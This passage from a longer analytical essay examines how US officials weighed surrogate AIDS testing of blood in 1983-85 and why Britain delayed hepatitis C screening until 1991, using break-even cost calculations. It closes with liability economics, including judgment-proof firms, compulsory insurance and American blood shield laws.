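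The CDC published a better figure in early 1985, reporting that 62% of donors linked to transfusion cases had the antibody. *Screening Tests for Blood Donors Presumed to Have Transmitted the Acquired Immunodeficiency Syndrome* (McDougal, Jaffe and colleagues, 1985) appears to be the source. The researchers examined 18 sets of donors, each with one suspect. If 11 of the 18 suspects had the antibody, the test's true sensitivity could easily be from about 36% to 83%. The researchers took their samples 12 to 50 months after the donations, so some suspects may have caught hepatitis B in the meantime.

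A study like this would have been hard to do in January 1983, when doctors knew of very few transfusion cases. But the Institute found no sign that anyone compared the conflicting figures and asked for better ones, even as more cases appeared.

### The break-even rate

The cost of the test was also in dispute, with estimates from $2.50 for plasma collectors to $12 for blood banks. To apply the break-even formula from the first section, suppose that each infection causes a loss of $1 million, and leave out the cost of discarded blood for now. At $12 per test and 62% sensitivity, the break-even harm rate is

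12 / (0.62 × 1,000,000) = 12 / 620,000, or about 1 in 52,000.

The other disputed figures give the following break-even rates:

| Cost per test | 25% sensitivity | 62% sensitivity | 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 248,000 | 1 in 360,000 |
| $12 | 1 in 21,000 | 1 in 52,000 | 1 in 75,000 |

The assumed $1 million is reasonable. A VSL of $12 million today is about $3.7 million in 1983 prices. If 60% of infected patients died of their original illness and AIDS killed nearly all the rest, the average loss per infected patient would be about $1.5 million. It would be lower if the analyst counted years of life, because many of the patients who survived their original illness were old.

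About 6% of donors had the antibody. At the invented service's $100 per discarded unit, discarding their blood adds $6 to the cost of testing each donation, bringing it to $18. This raises the break-even rate to 18 / 620,000, or about 1 in 34,000.

### One case per million

On 22 June 1983 the three blood organisations put the risk of AIDS from transfusion at about "one case per million patients transfused". The break-even rate is per donation, so this per-patient figure has to be converted. In the early 1990s about 4 million Americans received transfusions each year, from about 14 million donations. If the numbers were similar in 1983, one case per million patients meant four cases a year, or at most 1 infected donation in 3.5 million. At that rate, the test would have cost about $68 million for each infected donation it caught, and rejecting it would have been right.

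The estimate was wrong because it counted people who were already ill. A case of AIDS in 1983 came from an infection some time earlier, when the virus was much rarer. From June to December 1982, the CDC's count of AIDS cases rose from 355 to 788, so it was doubling in less than six months. If infections double every six months and every patient falls ill after the same delay, the number of new infections for each new case is as follows:

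| Delay from infection to illness | New infections for each new case |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 |
| 2 years | 16 |
| 3 years | 64 |
| 5 years | about 1,000 |

In 1983 many officials thought the delay between infection and AIDS was about a year, and two or three years at most. CDC data presented in Atlanta suggested 4 to 17 months. But those data were biased in the same way as the case counts, because when a disease is only a few years old, doctors have seen only the patients who fell ill quickly. Without treatment, HIV usually takes about a decade to cause AIDS.

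Even on their own assumptions, officials had reason to multiply the case count. If infected donations were doubling every six months, then with a three-year delay, four cases a year would mean 256 infections a year. That is about 1 in 55,000 donations, almost exactly the break-even rate before discards. Infected donations were probably no longer doubling that fast once high-risk donors began to stay away, but "one in a million" was still never a safe upper limit.

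A second reason for the low count was that many infected patients didn't live long enough to develop AIDS. *Risk of AIDS for recipients of blood components from donors who subsequently developed AIDS* reports on San Francisco patients who had received blood from 92 such donors. The researchers established what had happened to 336 of the patients by April 1986, and 223 had died, almost all from the condition that had made them need blood. Among the survivors and the patients with AIDS, 32 showed signs of infection, and only 7 of these had AIDS itself. (These early deaths matter less for the harm than for the count, because a patient who dies of something else first loses little from the infection.)

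The first good measurement came in 1985, when the direct test found HIV antibodies in 0.04% of donations, or 1 in 2,500. That is about 20 times the break-even rate of 1 in 52,000. The CDC calculated that if the rate had been the same in 1984, up to 7,200 of that year's 18 million transfused units of blood or blood components could have infected a patient. It separately estimated that about 12,000 living Americans had caught HIV from transfusions between 1978 and 1984.

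Many AIDS cases from untested blood were reported only years after infection. By September 1986, the CDC had counted only 686, including people with haemophilia, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). By June 1992, there were 4,619 transfusion cases, not including haemophilia patients. Mary Chamberland of the CDC gives a total of nearly 9,000 cases from unscreened blood and blood components by the end of 1999. The counts aren't strictly comparable because the CDC changed its definition of AIDS during these years. Nearly all of these patients caught the virus before April 1985.

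Much of the argument was about the test's sensitivity, but that disagreement could change the break-even harm rate by a factor of less than four, and the disagreement about cost could change it by a factor of about five. The blood organisations' estimate of the harm rate, 1 in 3.5 million, was too low by a factor of about 1,400. At that rate, no combination of the disputed figures for cost and sensitivity would have justified the test, but at 1 in 2,500, even a $12 test with 25% sensitivity would have been worth buying.

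Nobody could have known in January 1983 that the rate was anywhere near 1 in 2,500, but the decision to test didn't require knowing this. If there was a 7% chance that the rate was that high and a 93% chance that almost no blood was infected, testing would have roughly broken even, including the cost of discarded blood. Given the San Francisco baby, the haemophilia cases and the resemblance to hepatitis B, 7% seems a low estimate of that chance.

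### What Stanford found

Stanford University's blood bank didn't wait for agreement before it began screening donations on 1 July 1983. It used a different surrogate test, which compared the numbers of two kinds of white blood cell. AIDS patients had unusually few of one kind relative to the other. Stanford had the equipment because it was already doing research on the immune system.

Over two years, Stanford tested 33,831 donations and discarded 586. It kept samples, and when the direct test became available, researchers found HIV in 1.9% of the discarded donations, or about 11. Blood banks usually split a donation into three components for different patients, so Stanford may have protected as many as 33 people.

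The test cost $12, the same as the highest estimate for the core antibody test. Stanford spent about $406,000, or $37,000 for each infected donation it removed. Adding $100 for each discarded donation raises the cost per infected donation to about $42,000. Although around 98% of the discarded blood was harmless, the programme was still excellent value if each infection cost anything close to $1 million.

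Stanford is an imperfect guide to the rest of the country. It is near San Francisco, where AIDS was unusually common. Some blood bankers also feared that an AIDS-related test would attract high-risk donors who wanted to know whether they were infected. If that happened at Stanford, some of the 11 infected donations came in only because of the test. Few blood banks could have copied the programme, because the equipment was expensive and staff had to do the test by hand.

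Stanford's location matters less than it might seem, because infected donations were common enough nationally for a similar test to be worth its cost. Stanford removed 1 infected donation for about every 3,100 donations, while the national rate of infected donations in 1985 was 1 in 2,500. The test may not have been worth its cost in regions with little AIDS, and the Institute of Medicine thought the core antibody test would have been more useful in some areas than in others. Blood services could have started in San Francisco, New York and Los Angeles, and then used the results to decide whether to test elsewhere.

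San Francisco's main blood bank studied the core antibody test in 1983. The results correlated more closely with donors' ethnic origin than with their sexual orientation, and the director concluded that the test had no clear benefit. The bank adopted it anyway in May 1984 to reassure patients.

### The December meeting

The FDA's advisory committee on blood products met on 15 and 16 December 1983 to consider every available surrogate test. Its members knew that the CDC was about to publish evidence of AIDS from more than 30 transfusions. Dennis Donohue, who ran the FDA's blood division, proposed the core antibody test for plasma only, because the plasma industry had just a few central laboratories and could add a test more easily than blood banks could.

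The plasma companies suggested a task force that would consider the details and report in three months. One attendee, Ojala, worked for Cutter Biological, which made clotting concentrate. In a memo to colleagues three days later, *Trip Report. FDA/NIH Non-Specific Testing Meeting*, Ojala (1983) wrote that the companies had agreed on the proposal the evening before the meeting, and that its general purpose was to provide a "delaying tactic" against further testing. Cutter had already started core testing at its own centres.

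The committee's decision isn't entirely clear. According to the Institute, the committee didn't recommend surrogate testing and agreed to the task force. Ojala wrote that the committee accepted Donohue's proposal for plasma, with only the acting chairman against, and a blood centres' newsletter carried a headline to the same effect the following week. Both accounts could be true if the committee supported the test in principle and then let the task force postpone it. In that case the delay did more harm, because it held up a test that the committee already favoured.

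The task force was divided when it reported in March 1984. The majority opposed the test because it would exclude too many donors, about 15% of plasma donors and 6% to 7% of whole-blood donors. The minority argued that the test would also prevent some cases of unexplained hepatitis, and blood banks adopted it for that purpose a few years later. The minority's argument was a good one, and the break-even calculation above doesn't include this benefit.

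In April 1984 American researchers announced that they had isolated the virus that causes AIDS. Blood services expected a direct test soon and added no further screening in the 11 months before it became available.

### The case for the officials

Defenders of the blood services reasonably point out that the CDC was asking the services to turn away about one donor in 17 because of a correlation it hadn't published, for a disease that no one had yet proved was in the blood supply. The CDC's own AIDS working group concluded in early 1984 that the test would exclude far more donors than had AIDS, and would mainly calm people's fears.

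But as the first section showed, a test can be worth buying even when most of its positive results are false alarms. At an infection rate of 1 in 2,500, this test would have been worth its cost even though only about 1 in 240 of the excluded donors would have had HIV.

Shortages are a stronger objection, because the blood supply was barely adequate in 1983 and a patient who can't get blood may die. At 1 in 2,500, the test would have prevented an average loss of $248 per donation. Subtracting the cost of the test leaves $236, or about $3,900 for each of the 6% of donations lost. If a death is valued at $1 million, the test would have been a mistake if more than about 1 in 250 lost donations had led to a death. That seems unlikely if blood services had introduced testing gradually and recruited new donors, but it could have happened if they had started everywhere at once. Most of the loss would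 have come in the first year, because a blood service has to turn away each regular donor only once.

The worry about discrimination applied more to the questions than to the test. Many gay men were hiding their sexuality from employers and families, and blood bankers doubted that they would answer honestly in front of other donors. A blood test would have avoided this problem but excluded many Asian, African and Mexican American donors, who had higher rates of past hepatitis B and whose rarer blood types some patients needed. Blood services would also have struggled to explain to healthy donors what a positive result meant.

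The voluntary measures of March 1983 helped. *Pathogen Safety Issues Around the "Blood Scandals" 1995–2024* includes estimates that the risk of HIV from transfusions fell sharply as high-risk donors stopped giving blood, before the direct test was available. A fair assessment should credit officials with this and judge the core antibody test only by the infections that remained. But the 1985 rate of 1 in 2,500 was measured after two years of these policies, so the remaining infections were still common enough to justify the test.

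*Protecting the blood supply (1989)* goes further and calls preventing AIDS from transfusions the most successful part of the effort to control the disease, since transfusions accounted for only 2% of reported cases. That was about 1,000 of 50,000 cases. Ten years later the count of transfusion cases was almost nine times as high, so this defence used the same kind of number that officials had wrongly relied on in 1983.

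### The inquiry's findings

The Institute of Medicine concluded that blood bank officials and federal authorities "consistently chose the least aggressive option that was justifiable". It judged that both the core antibody test and direct questions about sex between men were reasonable to require in January 1983.

The committee tested three explanations and found good support for the first, that people disagreed about the costs and benefits of screening. It suspected that many of them would have been uncomfortable to learn that they were arguing about cost-benefit calculations, because they never wrote any down. The lack of written calculations probably made the argument harder to settle. Someone who had written "one in a million" next to a break-even rate of 1 in 52,000 would have seen that the decision depended on the first number, and might have asked where it came from.

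The committee also supported the second explanation, that political and organisational pressures stopped officials from acting on the information they had. These pressures included rivalry between the CDC and the FDA, opposition from gay groups and the blood industry, and an administration that disliked regulation.

The committee couldn't support the third explanation, that inappropriate incentives were to blame. This is hard to reconcile with other parts of its report, which attributed the industry's opposition to the test to "dollars and cents" and found that the FDA's advisers had let blood banks and plasma companies influence policy to the public's detriment. The committee may have meant that incentives weren't a separate cause, since it counted industry pressure under the second explanation. The Cutter memo is good evidence that some companies wanted a delay, but it can't explain why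 the proposal had already failed in January.

Hindsight may have influenced the finding that the test was reasonable to require, although the committee knew of this danger and tried to avoid it. The Infected Blood Inquiry, also with hindsight, found that it would not have been unreasonable to introduce the core antibody test in Britain. It thought the case was probably stronger in the United States, where hepatitis B was more common and AIDS had arrived about 18 months earlier. Britain would have lost fewer donors, because only 0.75% of samples in Bristol and 2.6% in north London tested positive. British officials planned a two-year study that would have begun in November 1984, but they never decided whether to introduce the test.

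### Infections the test might have prevented

A rough estimate from the CDC's figures is that the core antibody test would have prevented up to about 4,500 infections in 1984, if up to 7,200 transfused components carried HIV and the test had caught 62% of the infected donors. Around 60% of those patients would have died of their original illness anyway, which leaves about 1,800 people. If the test had caught only 25% of infected donors, that number would fall to about 700. These are upper limits, because the CDC assumed that every infected component passed on the virus and went to a different patient. There is no equally good basis for a 1983 estimate, and blood services would have needed months that year to introduce the test.

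The test would have done much less for people with haemophilia, about half of whom caught HIV. Many were already infected by 1983, and manufacturers made each lot of concentrate from the plasma of 1,000 to 20,000 or more donors. If 1 in 2,500 plasma donors had HIV, a lot made from 20,000 donors would contain plasma from eight infected donors on average. Excluding 62% of them would leave three, and about 95% of such lots would still be contaminated. At the same infection rate, the chance of contamination for a lot made from 1,000 donors would fall from about 33% to 14%. Making large lots safe required a way to kill the virus in the concentrate. The FDA approved a heat treatment in March 1983 to protect against hepatitis B, and in October 1984 the CDC announced laboratory experiments in which heating also inactivated HIV.

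## Britain's delay in screening blood for hepatitis C

British blood services decided against using a surrogate test for hepatitis C before a direct one existed. American scientists identified the virus in 1988 and soon developed a direct test, but Britain didn't use it routinely until 1 September 1991. Sir Brian Langstaff, the retired judge who chaired the Infected Blood Inquiry, counted 23 countries that had started sooner, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *Final report says UK infected blood scandal should have been avoided*.

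The inquiry's May 2024 report traces both decisions almost month by month. Officials usually said they were waiting for more evidence. Some of the waiting could have produced useful evidence, but much of it only postponed the cost.

### The study nobody funded

Hepatitis C often causes no symptoms for years, but it can lead to cirrhosis and liver cancer. Before 1988 doctors called it non-A non-B hepatitis, because they diagnosed it by ruling out hepatitis A and B. The two possible surrogate tests were for the liver enzyme ALT and for hepatitis B core antibodies, and American blood banks later adopted both.

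The Infected Blood Inquiry describes three studies that supported testing. In April 1981 American researchers who had followed 1,513 transfused patients reported that about 10% had developed non-A non-B hepatitis. They estimated that discarding the 3% of donations with the highest ALT would have prevented about 40% of these cases. A second American study put the proportion of preventable cases at about 30%, and found that 72% of donors with raised ALT weren't linked to any case. In 1982 an Australian study found hepatitis in only 2% of 842 heart patients, but suggested that core antibody testing might prevent about half the non-A non-B cases.

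British advisers worried about losing donors. A London blood centre had found in 1979 that ALT testing would exclude about 3% of new donors, many of them healthy, because alcohol and obesity also raise ALT. The advisers also suspected that the disease, like hepatitis B, was much rarer in Britain than in the United States. If so, testing would waste about as much blood as it would there but prevent far fewer infections.

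This was a good reason for a British study. In June 1981 Brian McClelland, who ran the blood service in south-east Scotland, proposed following 600 transfused patients for two years. His colleagues preferred to start with stored samples from an earlier study. They learned only in 1983 that power failures had destroyed many of the samples and that someone had thrown away the duplicates.

In January 1983 McClelland proposed a second study, to find out whether ALT and core antibody results predicted which donors would infect patients. It would have taken 18 months and cost £63,000, or less than 3p for each donation Britain collected in a year, but nobody funded it. AIDS then took up most of the blood services' attention, and the working party on hepatitis didn't meet between September 1983 and November 1986.

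By then the FDA's advisers had recommended both surrogate tests. The British working party instead planned a study that would test thousands of donors without following any patients. The study could show how much blood the tests would waste, but not how many infections they would prevent. Marcela Contreras, of the North London blood centre, pointed out the omission within days. McClelland told the inquiry that the working party had been "going round in very small circles some distance away from the target".

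In July 1987 the directors of the Scottish service argued in *The Lancet* that surrogate testing was "irrational, perhaps, but inescapable", because a proper trial would take three or four years. Contreras and her colleague John Barbara replied that blood services shouldn't adopt measures of unproven value. A trial would have been a good way to settle the question in 1981, but with each year that nobody started one, the need for a trial became a weaker reason to wait.

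On 28 April 1988 the health department agreed to pay for the study of donors. Twelve days later Chiron, a Californian company, announced that it had identified the virus. The government's advisers rejected surrogate testing in November 1989, and the study's final report concluded in 1990 that its findings couldn't settle the question.

### How many patients were infected?

Scottish officials relied on a report that found only 14 known cases in the west of Scotland over four years. One of its authors later wrote that 99% of cases went unreported, which would make the true number about 1,400. American officials had made a similar mistake over AIDS in 1983 by using the cases doctors had recognised to measure all infections.

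Harold Gunson, who led the blood service in England and Wales, made a much higher estimate in October 1986. He assumed that each year 3% of Britain's 750,000 transfused patients, or 22,500 people, caught the disease, and that a tenth of them would develop cirrhosis. If surrogate tests stopped 30% to 40% of these infections, they would prevent 6,750 to 9,000 infections a year and 675 to 900 cases of cirrhosis. Gunson warned that his figures might be too high, partly because measures against AIDS had already excluded some high-risk donors. He also noted that about half of transfused patients died of their original illness within a year.

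Gunson's estimate was far too high. The Hepatitis C Trust's *The Infected blood inquiry* puts the number of people infected by transfusions at about 26,800, almost all of them with hepatitis C. If the infections occurred at a steady rate from 1970 to 1991, there were about 1,200 a year, little more than a twentieth of his figure.

If the two surrogate tests together had cost £3 per donation, or about £7 million a year, each infection prevented would have cost £800 to £1,000 on Gunson's figures. On the later count, the cost would have been about £17,000 if the tests prevented a third of infections. Nobody had the later count in 1986, so it doesn't excuse the decision. But the difference is large enough that a British study of patients could have changed the decision, so the study was worth £63,000.

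### Two years of decisions about the direct test

Chiron's scientists published details of their test in April 1989. By October Gunson had no doubt that the test detected a virus that caused the disease. He estimated that testing every donation would cost £5.6 million a year.

On 6 November 1989 the committee that advised ministers on viruses in blood agreed to support the test if the FDA approved it and a British trial showed that it was practical. The trial cost £25,000 and took two weeks in December, and the three blood centres involved found the test easy to use. Gunson concluded that about 1 donation in 200 might be infected. After allowing for patients who would die of their original illness, he expected 6,250 infections a year, and thought a tenth of the patients who had previously been well might develop liver disease within ten years.

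A health department paper from January 1990 was much less favourable. It put the cost at £7.7 million and didn't quantify the benefits. It also suggested that perhaps 1% of patients who received infected blood would develop acute hepatitis, although a Spanish study presented four months earlier had found that about 60% developed non-A non-B hepatitis. The Infected Blood Inquiry couldn't tell where the 1% came from. The department may have been thinking only of patients with obvious symptoms, but patients without them could also develop liver disease.

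In April 1990 the committee asked for another study, of 25,000 to 50,000 donors. Gunson and at least one other member thought there was already enough evidence. The FDA licensed the test on 2 May, and American blood banks began using it immediately. In July the British committee accepted screening in principle, but wanted to compare Chiron's test with Abbott's. It found little difference, and in November it left the choice of test to each blood centre.

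Officials first asked the responsible minister, Baroness Hooper, for a decision in December 1990, and she approved screening in January 1991. They had suggested that it might start in April, but the start was postponed to July and then September so that blood services could evaluate newer versions of the tests.

### What the waiting achieved

As the product example showed, evidence is valuable only if it could change a decision. Waiting for it also forfeits the net benefit that the safeguard would have provided in the meantime. On Gunson's figures, if the direct test caught half of all infections, each month without it saved about £470,000 and allowed about 260 infections.

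| Reason for waiting | What the evidence could have changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| To follow transfused patients, as McClelland proposed in 1981 and 1983 | Whether to use surrogate tests | Nobody funded the studies |
| To study donors only, 1988–1990 | Mainly the estimate of lost donations | The study left the question open |
| To try the direct test in three centres, December 1989 | Whether the test was practical | The test worked well |
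| To get the FDA's approval, May 1990 | How far officials trusted the test | Britain took another 16 months to start |
| To compare two direct tests, 1990 | Which test to buy | There was little difference |
| To evaluate newer versions, 1991 | Which test to buy | The start moved from July to September |

The follow-up studies and the December trial were worth waiting for, at least for a limited time. The FDA's approval was also useful, but Britain had the means to evaluate the test itself and hadn't waited for American approval of its HIV test.

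The delays for the two comparisons of direct tests are much harder to defend, and the inquiry called the first "indefensible". The comparisons could affect which test a blood centre bought but not whether it should screen, and the centres could have compared the tests while screening with one of them. British blood services had screened for hepatitis B this way in the 1970s, starting with a test that detected only about 30% of infected donations and later replacing it with better ones.

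Money may have been one reason for the last postponement. In February 1991 a procurement official noted that regions would get no new funds for screening and wrote that delay "can only help". John Cash, who led the Scottish service's medical work, later testified that Gunson had described the second evaluation as a way to give the department time to sort out its finances. But the committee's minutes don't mention money, and the newer tests were expected to give fewer false positives.

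### The same day everywhere

The government and the blood services wanted screening to start on the same day throughout the United Kingdom. Huw Lloyd, the director of the Newcastle blood centre, could have begun in January 1991. When the national date slipped to September, he started in April without permission. Several other directors objected, and Cash called his action "disgraceful and mischievous".

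A common date let the blood services negotiate jointly with manufacturers, agree on what to tell donors, and avoid giving patients in one region safer blood than patients in another. But it made patients in regions that were ready wait for the slowest, which didn't help patients in the slowest regions. The inquiry concluded that Lloyd was right and that uniformity for its own sake didn't justify more infections.

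Having centres start screening at different times could also have provided better evidence. After Newcastle began, Gunson used its results to extend the evaluation, and four other centres started around June. Scotland also had the money and staff to start earlier, but its health department kept to the national timetable.

### The defence

The early direct test was inaccurate. In May 1989 the advisory committee heard that the test found only about half of infected donors, and in January 1990 the virologist Arie Zuckerman warned that up to half its positive results might be false. There was no confirmatory test, and doctors had no treatment to offer. Telling thousands of healthy donors that they might have a serious disease would have caused distress.

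These were good reasons for caution about what to tell donors, but much weaker reasons to give patients the blood. In November 1990 the committee decided that centres should discard any donation that tested positive but tell donors nothing until a laboratory had confirmed the result. Blood centres could probably have started screening this way earlier. They would have lost at most about 0.5% of donations, compared with about 4% for the two surrogate tests.

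Many officials also thought the disease was mild. John Forrester, a Scottish health official, called it "relatively benign" in 1987, and Barbara told the inquiry that he and Contreras had thought it less severe than hepatitis B. They had some reason to question the most alarming figures. American doctors had found cirrhosis in 10% to 20% of patients who had biopsies, but these patients were probably sicker than average. But a British health department doctor had warned in 1980 that the disease could cause progressive liver damage and sometimes kill quickly.

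Contreras made a better argument when she asked whether the NHS could use the money more effectively elsewhere. In June 1991 John Canavan, a health department official, described screening as "marginal in terms of cost benefit". Screening wasn't marginal on Gunson's estimate, because preventing an infection would cost only about £1,800. But the cost would be about £9,300 per infection prevented on the later count of about 1,200 infections a year.

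Jackson and colleagues' American figures suggested that preventing an infection saves half a QALY. At that rate, £9,300 per infection prevented comes to about £19,000 per QALY, or roughly £45,000 in today's prices. That is above NICE's threshold but below the Treasury's value of £70,000 per QALY. The better tests introduced in 1991 would have lowered the cost per QALY. Canavan's judgement therefore looks more reasonable now than it did on the evidence he had.

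The government's later defence was less accurate. In a parliamentary answer (Hansard, 1995), the health minister John Horam said that screening began when reliable tests first became available, and that expert advisers had opposed introducing it before 1991. But those advisers had accepted screening in principle in July 1990 and called for it "as soon as practicable" that November. According to the Infected Blood Inquiry, a later press release claimed that Britain couldn't have introduced screening any earlier.

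### The inquiry's view of cost and precaution

The Infected Blood Inquiry concluded that Britain should have begun surrogate testing in the first half of the 1980s, or by January 1987 at the latest, and replaced it with direct screening by March 1990. Officials had said they needed more research to justify testing, but later said they couldn't justify doing that research. Langstaff wrote that patient safety should have come first and that the search for certainty had prevented progress.

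He said cost was relevant but shouldn't have been the starting point. Yet he also agreed with the blood authority's concession, in a court case, that cost was not a factor in judging surrogate testing. These positions are hard to reconcile, and the second goes too far, because if cost didn't matter, the Netherlands would have to test every regular donor for HTLV.

One can criticise the British delay without such a strict rule. Contreras said that the blood services had aimed for "maximum benefit at minimal cost", but they seldom compared the two. By the end of 1989 Gunson had estimated both the cost of direct screening and the number of infections. Dividing the first by the second would have shown that screening was very good value on the information available.

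The inquiry didn't estimate how many infections earlier screening would have prevented, and said that the number for surrogate testing can't be known. By a rough calculation from the later count, the direct test would have prevented about 900 infections if it had caught half of those from March 1990 to September 1991. Surrogate tests would have prevented about 1,300 more if they had caught a third of those from January 1987 to March 1990. Many of these patients would have died of their original illness before hepatitis C harmed them.

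The figure for surrogate tests is particularly uncertain. Most British donors who tested positive on the direct test had neither surrogate marker, so the surrogate tests may have caught fewer than a third of infections. But some of those positives were false, which would make the surrogate tests look less effective than they were.

### What the public was entitled to expect

The High Court decided the case, *A v National Blood Authority*, in 2001. Mondaq's *Hepatitis C judgment* reports that 114 people infected by transfusions won compensation of more than £6 million, or at least £53,000 each on average. They sued under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes producers liable for defective products even if they weren't negligent. A product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect.

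According to the All England Law Reports' *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001), the blood authority argued that the public could expect it to take all reasonably available precautions, but not to supply 100% clean blood. It compared infected blood to a product that everyone knows carries some risk. Mr Justice Burton rejected this argument. He found that the public didn't know about and accept the risk of hepatitis C, according to the Infected Blood Inquiry's chronology. According to Mondaq, he considered it irrelevant whether the authority could have avoided the infection. He also refused a defence for dangers that science can't yet detect.

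A minister told the House of Lords that the judge had found the public entitled to blood that was "100 per cent safe" (Hansard, 2001). This entitlement concerns who should pay when blood infects someone, and it doesn't require a blood service to buy every available test. A patient can deserve compensation for an infection even if preventing it would have cost £10 million.

Burton nevertheless considered the timing and concluded that surrogate testing should have begun by March 1988 and direct screening by March 1990. Langstaff accepted the second date.

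### Australia and Canada

Australia is a fairer comparison with Britain than the United States is, because hepatitis after transfusion was relatively rare in both countries. Australia started direct screening in February 1990, three months before the FDA licensed the test and 19 months before Britain started. So a blood service could use the early test without waiting for the FDA, although the dates don't show how many infections this prevented.

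Some of the 23 countries are much less striking comparisons. Fourteen had begun screening, at least in part, by October 1990, but for five others Burton's timetable gives only an earliest possible date of March 1991.

Canada started direct screening in June 1990, but like Britain it had declined to adopt surrogate tests when American blood banks did. Its public inquiry, led by the judge Horace Krever, criticised that decision in 1997 and concluded that authorities shouldn't wait for scientific certainty before acting on a serious threat to health. Canadian researchers did at least study transfused patients, and found the two surrogate tests would have prevented 70% of hepatitis C infections. By the time they published this, direct tests had made the surrogate tests largely unnecessary. If Canada had introduced the surrogate tests in some regions first, it could have gathered the evidence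 while protecting some patients.

### After the inquiry

In December 2024 the British government said it accepted most of the Infected Blood Inquiry's recommendations, in full or in principle. The ones on blood safety mainly concern how hospitals use transfusions and record the results, not how the government should decide whether to buy a new test. Britain had already simplified that process in 2008, when it created a single committee to advise all its health departments on the safety of blood, tissues and organs. The group that reviewed hepatitis B testing worked for this committee.

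The emphasis on hospitals makes sense because avoiding an unnecessary transfusion protects the patient from any infection the blood might carry, including undiscovered ones. Audits cited by the inquiry found that 20% to 30% of transfusions in major specialties still fell outside national guidance.

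## When the organisation that pays is not the one harmed

British officials who postponed hepatitis C screening saved the health service money, while patients caught the infections. A manufacturer is often in a similar position. It pays for a safeguard, but its customers or strangers suffer most of the harm if it goes without one, so it can calculate its own costs and benefits correctly and still spend too little on safety.

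### What a test is worth to the firm

In the earlier example, a product has a 5% chance of a defect that would cause $2 billion of harm, and a $50 million safeguard prevents the harm. A test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is worth $33 million to a company that counts all of the harm. Suppose instead that the company would bear only 5% of the harm, through lawsuits and lost sales.

After a positive test result, the chance of a defect is about 32%, so the expected harm is about $643 million. The firm's share is about $32 million, which is less than the $50 million cost of the safeguard. The firm will therefore release the product without the safeguard whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing to it. The test is worth something to the firm only if the firm bears more than about 8% of the harm, which would bring its share above $50 million.

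| Share of harm the firm bears | Firm's choice if it doesn't test | Value of the test to the firm | Value of the test to everyone, including the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No safeguard | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | No safeguard | $2 million | $83 million |
| 25% | No safeguard | $15.5 million | $83 million |
| 75% | Safeguard | $35.5 million | $33 million |
| 100% | Safeguard | $33 million | $33 million |

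A firm that bears less than half of the harm won't buy the safeguard without a test, so the expected harm stays at $100 million. Testing would reduce this to a total cost of $17 million, saving $83 million rather than the original $33 million. A firm that bears 10% of the harm would still refuse to pay $5 million for the test.

A firm that bears only part of the harm doesn't always test too little. When the firm bears 75% of the harm, it values the test slightly more than society as a whole does, because a negative result saves it the full cost of the safeguard, while other people bear a quarter of the harm from any defect the test missed.

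### The judgment-proof problem

A firm may bear a small share of the harm it causes because it is small. A firm with $100 million of assets that causes $2 billion of harm can lose at most 5% of that amount, however strict the law is. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed how people and firms behave when they can't pay for all the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 has no more reason to avoid a liability of $100,000 than one of $30,000. An electric utility with $100 million of assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the utility would lose only the $100 million.

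Such a utility may be wrong to build the plant at all, and may also run it with too little care. How careful it is depends partly on which liability rule applies. Under *strict liability*, a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under *negligence*, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires.

Suppose a $30,000 precaution would cut the chance of a $1 million accident from 10% to 4%. It prevents $60,000 of harm on average, so it is worth buying. Under strict liability, a firm that can pay at most $400,000 reduces its expected payments by only 6% of $400,000, or $24,000, so the firm doesn't buy it. Under negligence, taking the precaution removes the firm's liability, which saves it an expected 10% of $400,000, or $40,000, so the firm buys it.

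A negligence rule therefore gives poorer firms a stronger reason to be careful, but courts have to judge which precautions are worth taking, which is hard for a harm that has never happened. A careful firm also pays nothing for the 4% risk that remains, so it may still engage in an activity that does more harm than good.

### Insurance, asset rules and mandatory tests

Liability insurance could make a firm pay for the whole risk in advance, but the firms with the fewest assets have the least reason to buy it. Someone with $30,000 in assets who bought $100,000 of cover would spend 70% of the premium on losses they would not otherwise have to bear. Governments therefore sometimes make insurance compulsory, as most American states do for drivers.

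In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) describes a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, the person's expected liability is only $1,000, while $500,000 of cover costs $5,000. If the insurer can see how careful its customer is, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves the person $500 in premiums, compared with only $100 in expected liability without insurance.

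In the product example, full insurance would cost $100 million for an untested product with no safeguard, but about $12 million after a negative test. A firm that had to insure would value the test at $33 million, the same as a firm that bore all the harm. However, the insurer would need to verify the test result and the safeguard, and for a harm with no history it would have no claims data for setting prices.

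Compulsory insurance can make things worse if the insurer can't observe how careful the firm is. A fully insured utility may spend less on training its operators, because it would no longer lose its own assets in an accident. Requiring firms to have a minimum level of assets avoids this problem but excludes some firms that should be allowed to operate. Shavell describes a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of harm but causes only about $100,000 on average. Requiring $2 million of assets would keep out owners who have less than that but would willingly pay the $100,000.

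A regulator can instead order the firm to run the test. This works even if the firm has few assets, as long as it must comply before it releases the product. But an order to test isn't enough, because a firm that bears 5% of the harm would run the test, get a positive result and release the product anyway. The regulator must also specify what the firm has to do after a positive result, or at least require it to publish the result. The same applies to laws that require audits of AI systems. Testing orders also depend on the regulator choosing the right test.

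### Blood shield laws and Alpha Therapeutics

American law made it harder for patients to sue over infected blood than over most faulty products. By 1986 almost every state had exempted blood banks from strict liability, according to Eckert's *AIDS and the Blood Bankers*. Many of these *blood shield laws* declared blood a service instead of a product. Patients had to prove negligence, and courts usually judged a blood bank by the custom of its trade, so a bank that took too few precautions was not negligent if the others took equally few.

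Most of the exemptions date from the 1960s, before there was a test for hepatitis B. Their supporters argued that nobody should be liable for passing on a germ they couldn't detect, and feared that lawsuits would make blood scarce. The first argument was much weaker once tests existed, but the exemptions remained. By contrast, Britain's High Court ruled in 2001 that the blood authority was liable even for infections it couldn't have avoided.

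Reputation didn't put much pressure on blood banks either. Most patients couldn't choose their blood supplier, and an infection that appeared years later was hard to trace. Eckert, an economist who favoured more competition, points out that blood banks took elaborate and costly care to avoid giving patients the wrong blood type, a mistake that kills quickly and obviously. They took less care over infections, which were more common but slower to appear. This suggests that blood banks were more careful when the harm was easier to trace to them, although matching blood types was also much easier than detecting an unknown virus. Blood banks also relied on unpaid volunteers, and couldn't offer money to replace the donors they turned away.

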